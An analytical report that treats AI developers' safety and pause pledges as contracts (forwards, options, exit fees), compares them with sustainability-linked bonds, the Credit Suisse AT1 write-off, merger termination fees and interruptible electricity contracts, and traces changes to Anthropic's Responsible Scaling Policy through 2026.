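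A developer may publish a safety policy without receiving anything in return and keep the right to rewrite it whenever it likes. For both reasons, the policy is probably not a contract. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, courts can sometimes enforce a statement on which somebody reasonably relied, but it is hard to argue that anyone reasonably relied on a document that openly allows its author to change it.

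Small limits on a promisor's freedom can make a promise binding. Katz describes how courts have found promises binding by reading in a duty to use best efforts or to act in good faith. In 1952 an Arkansas court held that an oil company's right to cancel a lease on ten days' notice did not make the agreement illusory, since the notice period was a commitment. By that reasoning, a developer that received insurance in exchange for its pledge and could amend the pledge only after six months' notice would be bound for at least six months.

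A paid option binds the party that granted it, even if the holder never uses it. If an insurer paid a developer for the right to require a pause, the developer could not withdraw that right before it expired. The payment might not even have to be real. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a signed, written option that merely recites a payment as binding if it proposes an exchange on fair terms within a reasonable time. An option to require a pause at a strike price of zero might fail the fair-terms requirement, because the developer would get nothing for pausing. If the developer held the option instead, the counterparty would have to pay the strike price if the developer paused, but nobody could sue the developer for choosing not to pause.

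Vague wording also creates options. In *An Embedded Options Theory of Indefinite Contracts*, Geis (2006) imagines a contract for "chicken" that does not specify the quality. The buyer can count on at least low-quality birds and may later sue for better ones if its own customers want them. The strike price is the cost of persuasion or litigation. The seller may have the opposite option, to insist that low-quality birds are good enough. Similarly, if a pledge applies when a model gives "substantial" help to weapon makers, both sides can wait to see what a pause would cost before arguing over what "substantial" means.

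A court may also throw out the whole agreement if it is too vague. Geis reports a study by Robert Scott of cases from the five years to 2002, in which courts struck down 55 of the 89 contracts whose vagueness was directly at issue. Litigated contracts are not typical, but a numerical trigger, such as Karnofsky's 10 percent, looks safer than one defined by an adjective.

Even an exact quantity in a contract can turn out to be flexible. In *Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster* (1971), which Katz discusses, a company had agreed to buy at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year. When the market price collapsed, it ordered less than a tenth of what the seller was due to ship in the first year. It argued that buyers in the fertilizer trade could reduce such minimums if they turned out not to need the goods, and a federal appeals court allowed a jury to hear the evidence. The court applied a rule about sales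 of goods, but if AI developers regularly relaxed their pledges as the triggers came closer, one of them might similarly argue that everybody had understood the pledges to be flexible.

### Exit fees and the penalty rule

An exit fee high enough to stop a developer from leaving may be too high for a court to enforce. Goetz and Scott write in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* that for more than five centuries courts have examined clauses that fix damages in advance. Courts enforce the agreed sum only if it is a reasonable forecast of the injury the promisee could prove. Otherwise, they treat it as a penalty.

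The severe case requires an exit fee of $15 billion. That fee would look modest if the counterparty bore all the harm, because it would lose $25 billion. If the counterparty bore only a tenth of the harm, it would have no loss to prove, and the same fee would look like a penalty. The rule against penalties is therefore most awkward when the promise protects people outside the contract, because an effective fee must then exceed the counterparty's own loss.

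The penalty rule may not apply when a contract lets a party choose between doing something and paying a set amount. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, which Katz says is common in the natural gas industry, the buyer promises to take a certain quantity or to pay for it anyway. Paying is one of two permitted ways to perform, so it is not a breach. A Pennsylvania court declined to apply the penalty rule to such a contract in 1983. Hollywood studios use similar "pay-or-play" contracts, under which they either employ a director or pay the salary. A contract that allowed a developer to pause or pay $15 billion might be enforceable on the same reasoning, but the developer could then honor it without pausing.

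A nonrefundable premium paid in advance does nothing to discourage exit, because the developer has lost the money whether it pauses or not. An advance payment affects the decision only if the developer gets it back by pausing, which makes it a deposit or a performance bond. Courts limit how much of a deposit the other side can keep. Tan's proposed escrow account, which a developer forfeits if it deploys without certification, could run into these limits in a private contract, but would not if a statute imposed the forfeiture.

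Courts do make exceptions. In 2004 a New York appeals court let a property developer keep the 25 percent deposits of buyers who had defaulted on luxury apartments, because the parties had negotiated at arm's length in a volatile market. Katz would exempt sophisticated parties in such markets from the penalty rule, a description that fits an AI developer and a large insurer. Scott and Triantis go further and treat high agreed damages as option prices, which they think courts have no more business regulating than other prices. Kraus and Scott, in *The Case Against Equity in American Contract Law*, also reject the penalty doctrine, along with other rules that let judges reconsider a bargain's fairness afterward. These are arguments for changing the law, so a developer and an insurer drafting a contract now could not rely on them.

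### Premium, strike price and option life

Katz describes an option by its premium, its strike price and its life, which is how long the holder has to decide. A $400 airline ticket with a $100 charge for changing the date is effectively an option with a $100 premium and a $300 strike price. The terms trade off against each other. If the holder has an even chance of using the option, a free option to buy a promissory note for $500 is worth about the same as one that costs $25 and has a strike price of $450. An option is worth more if it has a longer life or if the asset's value swings more, which is why sellers in commodity markets do not typically give options away.

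The balance between these terms also affects how the parties behave before the option expires. The holder has a reason to prepare for the outcomes in which it will use the option, and the writer still has a reason to prepare for the rest. If the counterparty holds the option, the developer keeps its right to proceed whenever H is below the strike price of $5 billion, so it has a reason to make the model safer. In the severe case, it would spend up to $15 billion to reduce the harm from $30 billion to just under $5 billion, which is also the most that the improvement is worth to both parties together.

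A forward gives the developer no incentive to make its model safer if the trigger depends only on capability, because the developer must pause however safe the model is. A developer's option doesn't provide this incentive either, because the developer decides by comparing its own gain with the strike price. A counterparty's option does, but it also rewards the developer for making the danger look smaller than it is. It would therefore work better for a counterparty that can run its own tests than for one that relies on the developer's reports.

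Another legal difference between a named option and an ordinary promise could matter before the trigger. If one side of an ordinary contract casts serious doubt on whether it will perform, the other may demand assurances, and an outright refusal to perform counts as an immediate breach. The holder of an option owes no assurances, because it never promised to use the option. Suppose a developer's chief executive said publicly that the company would never pause while a rival was training a larger model. The counterparty might be able to sue at once under a forward, but would have no claim if the developer held an option.

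Katz gives two main reasons why a seller might still grant a free option. Companies that trade repeatedly may not bother to charge for each option, and a seller with a new product may use a free option to show confidence in it. A generous warranty is cheaper to provide if the product is good. Similarly, a developer risks less by giving an outsider the right to stop a model if it expects the model to be safe. An unpaid pledge could therefore be informative, but only if it is hard to withdraw, because even a careless developer could make a pledge that it can later delete.

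### Who will invest in making the pledge work?

A pledge may also require spending that is useless outside the relationship. An auditor might train its staff on one developer's systems and build secure facilities for testing that developer's models. Once the auditor has spent the money, the developer can press it for better terms. An auditor that expects this will spend too little. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a classic example is Fisher Body's investment in the specialized dies it used to stamp car bodies for General Motors.

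Edlin and Reichelstein show that an ordinary fixed contract can solve the problem when one side invests. To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose a seller can buy equipment that saves $1 on every unit it makes. The efficient quantity will be either 60 or 140 units, with equal probability, so the equipment saves $100 on average. The parties can renegotiate the quantity later and will split any gains equally.

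| | Seller's return if 60 units are efficient | Seller's return if 140 units are efficient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual saving | $60 | $140 | $100 |
| No contract | $30 | $70 | $50 |
| 100 units, order to perform | $80 | $120 | $100 |
| 100 units, damages | $100 | $120 | $110 |

Without a contract, the seller would not spend $60 on equipment worth $100. With a contract for 100 units and a court that orders performance, the seller gets too much of the saving from the equipment when demand is low, which Edlin and Reichelstein call a "breach subsidy", and too little when demand is high, which they call a "holdup tax". The two cancel out in this example, so the seller invests the right amount. If the court awards damages instead, the subsidy is larger and the seller would invest too much, but reducing the contract to about 87 units would correct this.

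When both sides invest, court orders to perform can still work if costs and valuations meet a technical condition, but damages generally cannot. This favors a forward contract enforced by court order if, for example, the developer and the auditor both have to build testing systems.

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) show that an option contract can produce efficient investment. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the contract sets a different payment for each choice. This result requires a court that can verify delivery. In the well-known model by Oliver Hart and John Moore to which they were responding, the court sees only whether trade took place, not who prevented it, and the parties invest too little under any contract. The economics therefore gives no general reason to prefer forwards to options, and either can work if the court can observe enough.

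Several of the assumptions behind these results do not hold for safety work. Edlin and Reichelstein assume that renegotiation costs nothing and that both sides know all the costs and benefits by the time they bargain. A developer and a regulator arguing over a pause would probably disagree about both V and H. In their model, investment also benefits the investor directly, by lowering its own costs. Goeller and Stremitzer call such investment "selfish", as opposed to "cooperative" investment, which benefits the other side. Safety research is largely cooperative, and most of its beneficiaries are not parties to the contract.

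In theory, contracts may do nothing to encourage cooperative investment if the parties can renegotiate. But in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz tested this in a laboratory with 490 participants and found that option contracts significantly improved the incentive to invest compared with no contract. That is a reason to keep considering contracts for safety work, though a laboratory game has far smaller stakes and no outside victims.

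When work can't be measured directly, a contract can tie payments to a signal of it, such as a test score. Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, find that a suitable signal can make efficient investment possible in cases where a simple option contract fails. If the signal is noisy, however, the best contract includes terms that courts might consider punitive and refuse to enforce under the penalty rule. Tests for dangerous capabilities are noisy, so a contract that relied on them could face the same problem.

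The most serious difficulty is that a court may be unable to tell a good safeguard from a bad one. *Incomplete Contracts, Non-Verifiable Quality, and Renegotiation* (Lülfesmann, 1995) models a seller that can deliver either an innovative product or a cheaper standard one, under a contract that cannot distinguish between them. If the seller can insist on delivery, as it can under an option contract or an order to perform, it has no incentive to invest in the innovative product. The buyer must accept the standard product or pay for a better one. An "at-will" contract, under which either side may refuse to trade, does better because the buyer can reject poor quality. It can produce efficient investment by both sides, as long as the standard product is sometimes worth trading.

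A developer that has promised "adequate safeguards" is in a similar position to this seller. It could install a filter that satisfies the wording but is easy for a determined user to get around, then demand whatever the contract offers in return. A counterparty with a right to exit, such as an insurer that reviews the safeguards each year before renewing its cover, can reject the filter without having to prove to a judge that it is inadequate.

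## How conditional contracts have worked in other industries

Other industries have long used contracts in which a stated event changes what one side owes, and in several cases the event has happened. The table describes four kinds of these contracts. The last column is an interpretation, since none of these industries describes its contracts as models for AI pledges.

| Contract | Who chooses | Who judges the trigger | Closest form of pledge |
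|---|---|---|---|
| Bond that pays more interest if the borrower misses an environmental target | The borrower | The borrower reports, and an outside firm usually checks | Forward with an exit fee |
| Bank bond that a regulator can cancel in a crisis | The regulator | The regulator | Counterparty's option with a strike price of zero |
| Merger with a fee for a buyer that withdraws | The buyer, unless a court can order the purchase | A court | Developer's option or forward, depending on the remedy |
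| Cheaper electricity for a customer that accepts power cuts | The supplier | The supplier, usually by the market price | Counterparty's option |

### Bonds with an environmental target

The borrower in a sustainability-linked bond can spend the money on anything, but pays more interest if it fails to meet a target by a set date. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, give the example of Holcim, a cement company that borrowed €850 million until 2031 at 0.5 percent a year. The rate rises by 0.75 percentage points if Holcim fails to cut its emissions to 475 kilograms of carbon dioxide per ton of cement material by 2030. The increase would cost Holcim about €6.4 million a year, but the bond matures soon after the target date.

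A borrower that misses the target in a sustainability-linked bond and pays the extra interest has not broken the contract, so the bond is close to a "pause or pay" pledge. The extra interest goes to the investors, although the emissions harm everyone. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* compares the extra interest, from the investors' side, to a binary option, which pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Investors collect more when the borrower fails, so they have little financial reason to press it to succeed.

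Kölbel and Lambillon asked whether the penalties were large enough to matter. They matched 145 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies, in the same currency, with the same seniority, and as close as possible in date, maturity and size. The sustainability-linked bonds paid 0.09 percentage points less interest on average. That difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to a significant 0.215 points once they controlled for credit risk and interest rates. The average borrower saved $7.1 million and could pay at most $4.1 million for missing its target, so it would come out $3 million ahead even if it did nothing about its emissions. Larger penalties did not bring larger savings, and the discount had largely disappeared by 2022.

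Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, object that this method ignores the value of the penalty to investors. An investor who may later receive extra interest should accept slightly less interest at the start, so some of the apparent discount is a fair price. The objection is weaker against the comparison of $7.1 million with $4.1 million, which already assumes that the borrower pays the penalty in full. Berrada and colleagues also found that 36 percent of the bonds sold for more than they would have been worth if the penalty were certain, so those investors gave up more than the penalty could ever pay them. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024), who studied trading after the first sale, put the average discount at only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points.

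Borrowers can also shrink the penalty by setting a late target date, which leaves less time for the higher interest rate to apply. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022), a World Bank study of 208 bonds, found that in bonds that raised the rate for missing a target, the target date came on average 57 percent of the way through the bond's life. In bonds that lowered the rate for meeting the target, where borrowers benefit from an early date, the average was 36 percent. An extra 0.25 percentage points of penalty was associated with a target date that came later by about 11 percent of the bond's life. Companies with high carbon dioxide emissions were more likely to set late dates.

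Borrowers could also avoid the penalty by repaying early. About 65 percent of the bonds gave the borrower some right to do this, compared with 12 percent of ordinary corporate bonds. Most of these rights didn't help borrowers avoid the penalty, because they required paying all the remaining interest or allowed repayment only in the last three months. But 40 bonds, or 19 percent, had a right that could help. Among the bonds that had both such a right and a rise in interest as the penalty, fewer than half charged the borrower extra for repaying early after missing the target. The average charge was a one-time payment of 0.154 percent of the loan.

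A borrower that missed its target on a ten-year, $1 billion bond with the average target date and the average penalty of 0.312 points a year would pay about $13 million in extra interest if it kept the bond to maturity. If it repaid the bond immediately after the target date, it would pay about $1.5 million at the average early-repayment charge, or nothing if the contract had no such charge. An AI pledge attached to an insurance policy or a loan would have the same weakness if the developer could cancel the policy or repay the loan shortly before its model was due for testing.

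The best-known company to miss its target was Enel, an Italian power company and the largest issuer of sustainability-linked bonds. Enel's *Sustainability-linked financing report* lists a 2023 target of 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, compared with emissions of 229 grams in 2022. Enel emitted 160 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2023, missing the target mainly because it burned more coal than it had expected, according to *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2025), a report by the energy research institute IEEFA. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

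Interest on about €10 billion of Enel's bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the cost at around €25 million a year, and S&P Global (2023) reported that Enel had earlier estimated about €80 million over the life of the bonds. The annual cost was less than 1 percent of the €3.2 billion that Enel invested in renewable energy in 2024. Its emissions fell to 101 grams that year, and it kept issuing the bonds. Its next targets vary in ambition, though. IEEFA points out that Enel has already beaten its 2027 target of 115 grams.

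A small penalty might still accompany a real change in behavior. Berrada and colleagues found that after issuing these bonds, companies cut their carbon intensity about 7 percentage points a year faster than companies that had issued none, when the average rate was about 6 percent. That is a large difference for such a small penalty. Their model predicts that a borrower will make the effort only if the penalty is big enough relative to the cost of reaching the target, so one explanation is that the targets cost little to reach. Another is that companies already planning to cut emissions chose to sell the bonds, which a comparison of issuers with non-issuers cannot fully rule out.

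Newer research suggests that investors care whether there is a penalty but not how big it is. Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, in *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, used documents for more than 800 bonds issued between 2019 and 2025. Companies borrowed more cheaply if the contract included a rise in interest as a penalty, but the size of the rise made no clear difference. Of the reports that gave a clear status, 58 percent showed that the company was off track, and investors had no detectable reaction to this news. In one test, borrowing costs rose by about 0.17 percentage points when a report was missing at the contractual deadline, but another test of missing reports found no effect.

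Many more target dates have arrived since Enel's. Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025) counted more than 250 bonds with deadlines in 2025, up from roughly 24 in 2024. Air France-KLM and the hotel company Accor are among the companies that have since disclosed missing their targets, according to Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*. A fund manager at Ostrum Asset Management told the magazine that the penalties are too small to deter large companies, and that the real deterrent is more expensive borrowing next time. Long and colleagues' results give that claim little support so far. Meanwhile, new issues fell by 49 percent in 2024 and by another 35 percent in the first half of 2025, according to IEEFA.

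As with AI pledges, most of the harm falls on outsiders and the company supplies the measurements. But emissions are far easier to measure than a model's ability to help a terrorist, and a company that misses an emissions target can make up for it the following year. These bonds show that a contract can make a company publish an embarrassing number on a fixed date. Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute told the pensions magazine IPE that without the bonds, some of these companies might not be telling investors how they were doing.

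### The Credit Suisse write-off

Banks sell Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds to investors who agree to take losses in a crisis, so that taxpayers do not have to. Depending on the contract, the bonds either turn into shares or become worthless. Investors receive higher interest in return, which works like an option premium. Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, paid 9.75 percent on the AT1 bonds it sold in June 2022.

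On March 19, 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, which was running out of cash as customers withdrew deposits. The same day, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, worth about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. According to DLA Piper's *Swiss Court Strikes Down AT1 Bond Write-Off* (2025), the order relied on Article 5a of an emergency ordinance the government had only just enacted. The bondholders received nothing, while the shareholders, who normally lose everything before any bondholder loses anything, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. UBS gained most directly, because it acquired a bank with 16.5 billion francs less debt.

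FINMA also relied on the bonds' terms, which provided for a write-off in a "viability event". Such an event could include extraordinary government support, and Credit Suisse had just received emergency loans with a government guarantee. The bondholders replied that the bonds existed to replace lost capital, and that the bank was short of cash, not capital.

In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court agreed with the bondholders, finding that Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements and that the viability event had not occurred. It also held Article 5a unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) explains that the ruling revoked the write-off order without restoring the bonds, so about 3,000 appellants still did not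 know whether anyone would pay them. Reuters' *How Credit Suisse's CoCos could rise from the dead* (2025) reported that claims on the bonds rose to a third of the bonds' face value.

FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which has since favored the authorities in several related cases:

- In March 2026 it refused three investors access to confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reported.
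- It upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue when it dismissed a claim for damages against the state, a decision that Feller and Frey (2026) analyzed in September.
- In October it ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully canceled bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management. The lower court had held that the government could only suspend them, and the Supreme Court thought this reading of the law too narrow, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

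By late October 2026 it had not decided the write-off case itself. The rulings on emergency powers bear on whether the government could authorize the write-off by ordinance. They are less relevant to whether the contractual trigger had occurred, but a valid ordinance might make that question unimportant. Bondholders have also sued in other countries, and in July a New York appeals court rejected their appeal in a suit against Switzerland (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026). IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026) also reports at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties.

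FINMA was like a counterparty with an option to require a pause, which it could exercise for free whenever it decided the trigger had occurred. This let it act within a weekend, and the takeover went ahead while the courts considered the legality of its action for more than three years. A regulator facing a dangerous model would also want the pause to come before the lawsuit. But a developer that had watched the Credit Suisse case would demand a high premium for giving a regulator that power, or a much tighter definition of the trigger. If a court eventually rules for the bondholders, it can compensate them with money. It could also award a developer money for a wrongful pause, but it could not restore a lost lead over a rival.

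### Triggers that depend on a market price

Using a market price as the trigger may avoid such disputes, since nobody has to interpret a price, but the trigger can affect the price. Some economists have proposed bank bonds that convert into shares automatically when the bank's share price falls to a set level. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, show that this can leave the share price undetermined if conversion transfers value between shareholders and bondholders. The share price then depends on whether investors expect conversion, and conversion depends on the share price.

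Suppose a bank has 1 billion shares and $10 billion in convertible bonds, and would have $16 billion left after paying all its other debts. If the share price falls to $5 or below, the bonds convert into 3 billion new shares.

If investors expect no conversion, the shareholders own the remaining $6 billion and each share is worth $6, which is above the trigger, so the bonds do not convert. If investors expect conversion, the $16 billion is split among 4 billion shares and each is worth $4, which is below the trigger, so the bonds convert. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and a speculator who could briefly push the price down might cause a conversion that the bank's finances did not require.

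A transfer in the other direction, from bondholders to shareholders, can leave no workable share price. Suppose the bank has $14 billion and the bonds are canceled at the trigger, as Credit Suisse's were, instead of converting. If the bonds survive, each share is worth $4, which is low enough to cancel them, but canceling them raises the value of each share to $14, which is too high to trigger the cancellation.

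The problem disappears if the bonds convert into 2 billion shares, worth exactly $10 billion at the trigger price of $5. Neither side then gains or loses from the conversion itself, and each value of the bank is consistent with only one share price. But Sundaresan and Wang note that this condition rules out using conversion to punish the bank's managers or shareholders for taking too much risk.

The same circularity would affect an AI pledge that relied on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Suppose a developer must pause if the market puts the chance of a disaster above 10 percent, and the true chance is 15 percent without a pause and 3 percent with one. A price of 15 percent would trigger a pause, making 3 percent the right price, but at 3 percent the developer would not pause and the chance would return to 15 percent. A pledge tied to the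 developer's share price or insurance premium could have a similar problem if a pause changed either one. A test of the model's capabilities avoids the problem because a pause does not change a score the model has already received. Traders could also estimate the risk assuming no pause, though such a market would be hard to settle if the developer did pause.

### Buyers that pay to leave a merger

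A company that agrees to buy another usually has to wait months for financing, shareholder votes and regulators' approval. If conditions worsen in the meantime, the buyer may want to withdraw. Many merger agreements contain a reverse termination fee, which the buyer pays to the target company if the purchase fails for specified reasons. ("Reverse" distinguishes it from the more traditional fee that a target pays for accepting a better offer.)

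Some of these fees cover events that neither company controls. AT&T agreed to such a fee when it tried to buy T-Mobile USA in 2011, and owed $3 billion in cash plus radio spectrum after the US government opposed the merger. A fee of this kind works like insurance and does not give the buyer the option to back out of the purchase.

Other fees apply when the buyer refuses to complete the deal. If the agreement makes the fee the target's only remedy, the buyer holds an option, because it can either buy the company at the agreed price or pay the fee and leave. In 2007 the investment firm Cerberus agreed to buy United Rentals, an equipment rental company, for about $4 billion excluding debt. Credit markets then deteriorated and Cerberus withdrew. United Rentals asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to order Cerberus to complete the purchase.

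One clause in the agreement seemed to allow such an order, while another seemed to limit United Rentals to a fee of $100 million. The court found the contract ambiguous. It ruled for Cerberus because United Rentals knew, or should have known, that Cerberus understood the agreement to rule out an order, and did not correct that understanding. Cerberus paid the $100 million, or 2.5 percent of the price. The agreement had in effect given Cerberus an option to buy the company, although United Rentals' shareholders had believed they had a sale.

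Elon Musk's April 2022 agreement to buy Twitter was better drafted. It set a price of $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion, and a reverse termination fee of $1 billion. Technology shares fell over the following months, and in July Musk announced that he was terminating the agreement, alleging that Twitter had misled him about fake accounts. Twitter's shares soon traded near $33. At that price, he would have been paying roughly $16 billion more than the market value, so he would have been better off paying $1 billion to leave the deal.

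But the agreement also let Twitter seek an order of specific performance, which would make Musk provide his share of the money and complete the purchase, as long as the banks' loans were available. Twitter sued for one within days, and the court scheduled a trial for October. Early that month, Musk offered to go ahead at the original price, and he completed the purchase on October 27, with shareholders receiving the full $54.20 a share. The court never ruled on whether he had to buy. The prospect of an order was apparently enough, though other considerations, including the trial itself, may also have influenced him.

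The condition about bank loans was a possible weakness, since a buyer might escape by letting its financing fall through. The same judge had dealt with this problem in 2021 in *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE*, a dispute over the sale of a cake-decoration company. The buyer's loans had not come through, but she ordered it to complete the purchase because its own breach had contributed to their failure. A party that helps cause a condition to fail cannot use that failure to escape the contract. The same principle might stop a developer from avoiding its pledge by not running the test that would show its model had reached the trigger.

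An AI pledge would likely be harder to enforce than Twitter's deal with Musk. Twitter's shareholders stood to lose billions if the company accepted the fee, so the board had a strong reason to sue. The court could also have easily checked whether Musk had paid. And although three months from lawsuit to trial is very fast for a case of that size, a developer could train and release another model in that time.

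### Electricity customers that accept power cuts

Electricity suppliers sometimes have to reduce demand quickly, such as when a power station fails on a hot afternoon. Many offer large customers a lower price in exchange for the right to interrupt their supply. Gedra and Varaiya (1993), in *Markets and Pricing for Interruptible Electric Power*, proposed a contract for this purpose called a callable forward. The customer buys a unit of power in advance and sells the supplier a call option to take it back. The discount is the premium for that option, and the strike price is what the supplier pays if it interrupts.

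For example, suppose a megawatt-hour costs $50 in advance and the supplier's option to take it back for $200 is worth $8, so the customer pays $42. If the market price reaches $500 on the day, the supplier pays the customer $200 and keeps power worth $500. A factory that would have earned $150 from using the power is $50 better off than if it had operated, in addition to the $8 discount. On a normal day, the market price stays below $200 and the factory runs.

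Customers choose the strike price. A hospital would choose a very high one and get almost no discount, while a warehouse with spare refrigeration might accept a low one for a larger discount. The supplier exercises the options with the lowest strike prices first, so the customers who would lose least from an interruption lose power first. The supplier doesn't need to ask customers what an interruption would cost them, because their choice of contract shows it.

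This case is the closest of the four to the counterparty's option in the worked example. It also suggests how to deal with a developer that exaggerates what a pause would cost. The counterparty could offer a menu of contracts in which a higher strike price came with a smaller premium. A developer that expected to lose little from a pause would do best with a low strike price, and one that expected to lose a lot would give up some premium for a high one. The counterparty would have to offer the menu well before the trigger, when the developer itself might not know how valuable its model would be.

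The comparison fails on funding, since the supplier can pay the $200 out of power worth $500, while the counterparty to a pause has no such source. Interruptions also last hours, and a factory that stops for an afternoon does not usually lose customers to competitors.

Customers respond to these payments, though not always as the supplier intends. Wolak (2006) studied an experiment in Anaheim, California, that paid households for using less electricity than a reference level on selected hot days. Households could choose whether to cut back. On average, they used about 12 percent less in the peak hours than a comparison group. But Wolak also found signs that they used more than usual on other days, which raised the reference level and increased their payments.

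In 2013 Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, agreed to a $10 million penalty to settle Federal Energy Regulatory Commission allegations that it had deliberately inflated the baseline used to calculate its payments for reducing electricity use. The agency said the mill ran its own generator less than usual while the baseline was being set, and so bought more power from the grid. It could then collect payments for simply returning to normal. A developer with a right to payment for pausing could similarly announce an expensive training run it never meant to carry out. The strike price should therefore depend on facts an outsider can check before the trigger, such as signed contracts for computing power.

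A customer can also earn more by stopping work than by continuing. Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin in Texas, reported $31.7 million in credits for cutting its electricity use in August 2023. The bitcoin it produced that month was worth about $9 million. Its data centers, like an AI developer's, hold many computers that use a lot of power, so shutting down computation on request is technically feasible if the payment is high enough. However, Riot's machines could resume where they left off, and its competitors' progress did not make its next bitcoin much less valuable.

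California's experience with large electricity customers is less encouraging. Many had for years accepted discounts in exchange for letting utilities interrupt their power, which seldom happened until the state's electricity crisis in the winter of 2000 to 2001, when interruptions became frequent. Some customers kept running and risked penalties, and many wanted to leave the program. In January 2001 the state's utilities commission suspended the penalties. The customers had acted like an AI developer that readily signs a commitment while its trigger looks distant, although they had also received discounts for agreeing.

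### What the cases have in common

In both emergencies, a public authority changed the terms after the trigger. The Swiss government gave its regulator a new power to impose the loss on bondholders, while California's commission excused the customers from the duty they had accepted. An AI trigger would probably also come at a tense moment, perhaps with a foreign rival close behind. A government might then enforce the pledge more harshly than its wording allowed, or release the developer from it. Neither a forward nor an option prevents this unless the contract also binds the government, which is difficult when the government makes the law.

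Private enforcement worked best where the party that could enforce the contract had a lot of its own money at stake. Twitter's board sued within days, and Credit Suisse's bondholders were still in court more than three years later. Investors in sustainability-linked bonds did not need to sue because the extra interest was due automatically, but they also had no reason to demand lower emissions. Similarly, a counterparty to an AI pledge would have no reason to demand a pause if it collected a fee whenever the developer failed to pause.

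The cases give conflicting evidence on how much the size of a penalty matters. Cerberus abandoned its acquisition when the exit fee was 2.5 percent of the price, while Musk completed his when a court might not have let him pay to leave. Both outcomes fit the payoff arithmetic, in which a developer exits whenever the fee is smaller than the loss from staying. Yet companies with sustainability-linked bonds cut emissions faster even though the penalties were tiny relative to their investment budgets. These findings are compatible if most of the environmental targets were cheap to reach. In that case, the bonds are poor evidence that a small fee would keep a developer in an expensive pause, and the mergers are better evidence of how a developer would respond.

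The four industries also differ in who judges whether the trigger has been met. Enel's missed target has not led to a court case because outsiders checked a published number, but companies chose the numbers and dates themselves, often to their own advantage. FINMA could respond to a situation that the contracts had not clearly foreseen, but years of litigation followed. A pledge could combine the two approaches. A measured capability would automatically trigger a short pause, and an outside body could extend it, with payment if a court later found the extension unjustified. None of the four industries has tested that combination.

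## What AI developers have promised, and what happened at the trigger

Twitter's board and Credit Suisse's bondholders could go to court because they had contracts, but hardly anyone outside an AI company has a contract that covers its safety pledges. One can still read the pledges as contracts by asking who could enforce them, what the trigger is, who judges it, what the developer must do, what it gets in return, and who may withdraw and with what consequences. The large developers' published policies give no outsider a right to enforce them, and nobody pays a developer for following its own policy. The other answers differ between companies and over time, and Anthropic's policy has the longest history.

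### From a pause commitment to a policy with two columns

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, read much like a forward contract. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post announcing the policy, described the company as having "formally committed" to it.

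That central promise stayed in place through 2025, but Anthropic loosened the terms around it in steps recorded in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024, the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that its models were well short of each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would no longer trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards.

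The changelog gives reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive. For example, frequent assessments had crowded out better ones, and fixed tests soon went out of date. But each change reduced a duty or left more to the company's judgment, which gave the company a little more of an option holder's freedom.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the central promise. For each dangerous capability, it lists precautions that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations "unilaterally". It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it called "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

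### The dispute over the 2026 change

Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. According to the policy, this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

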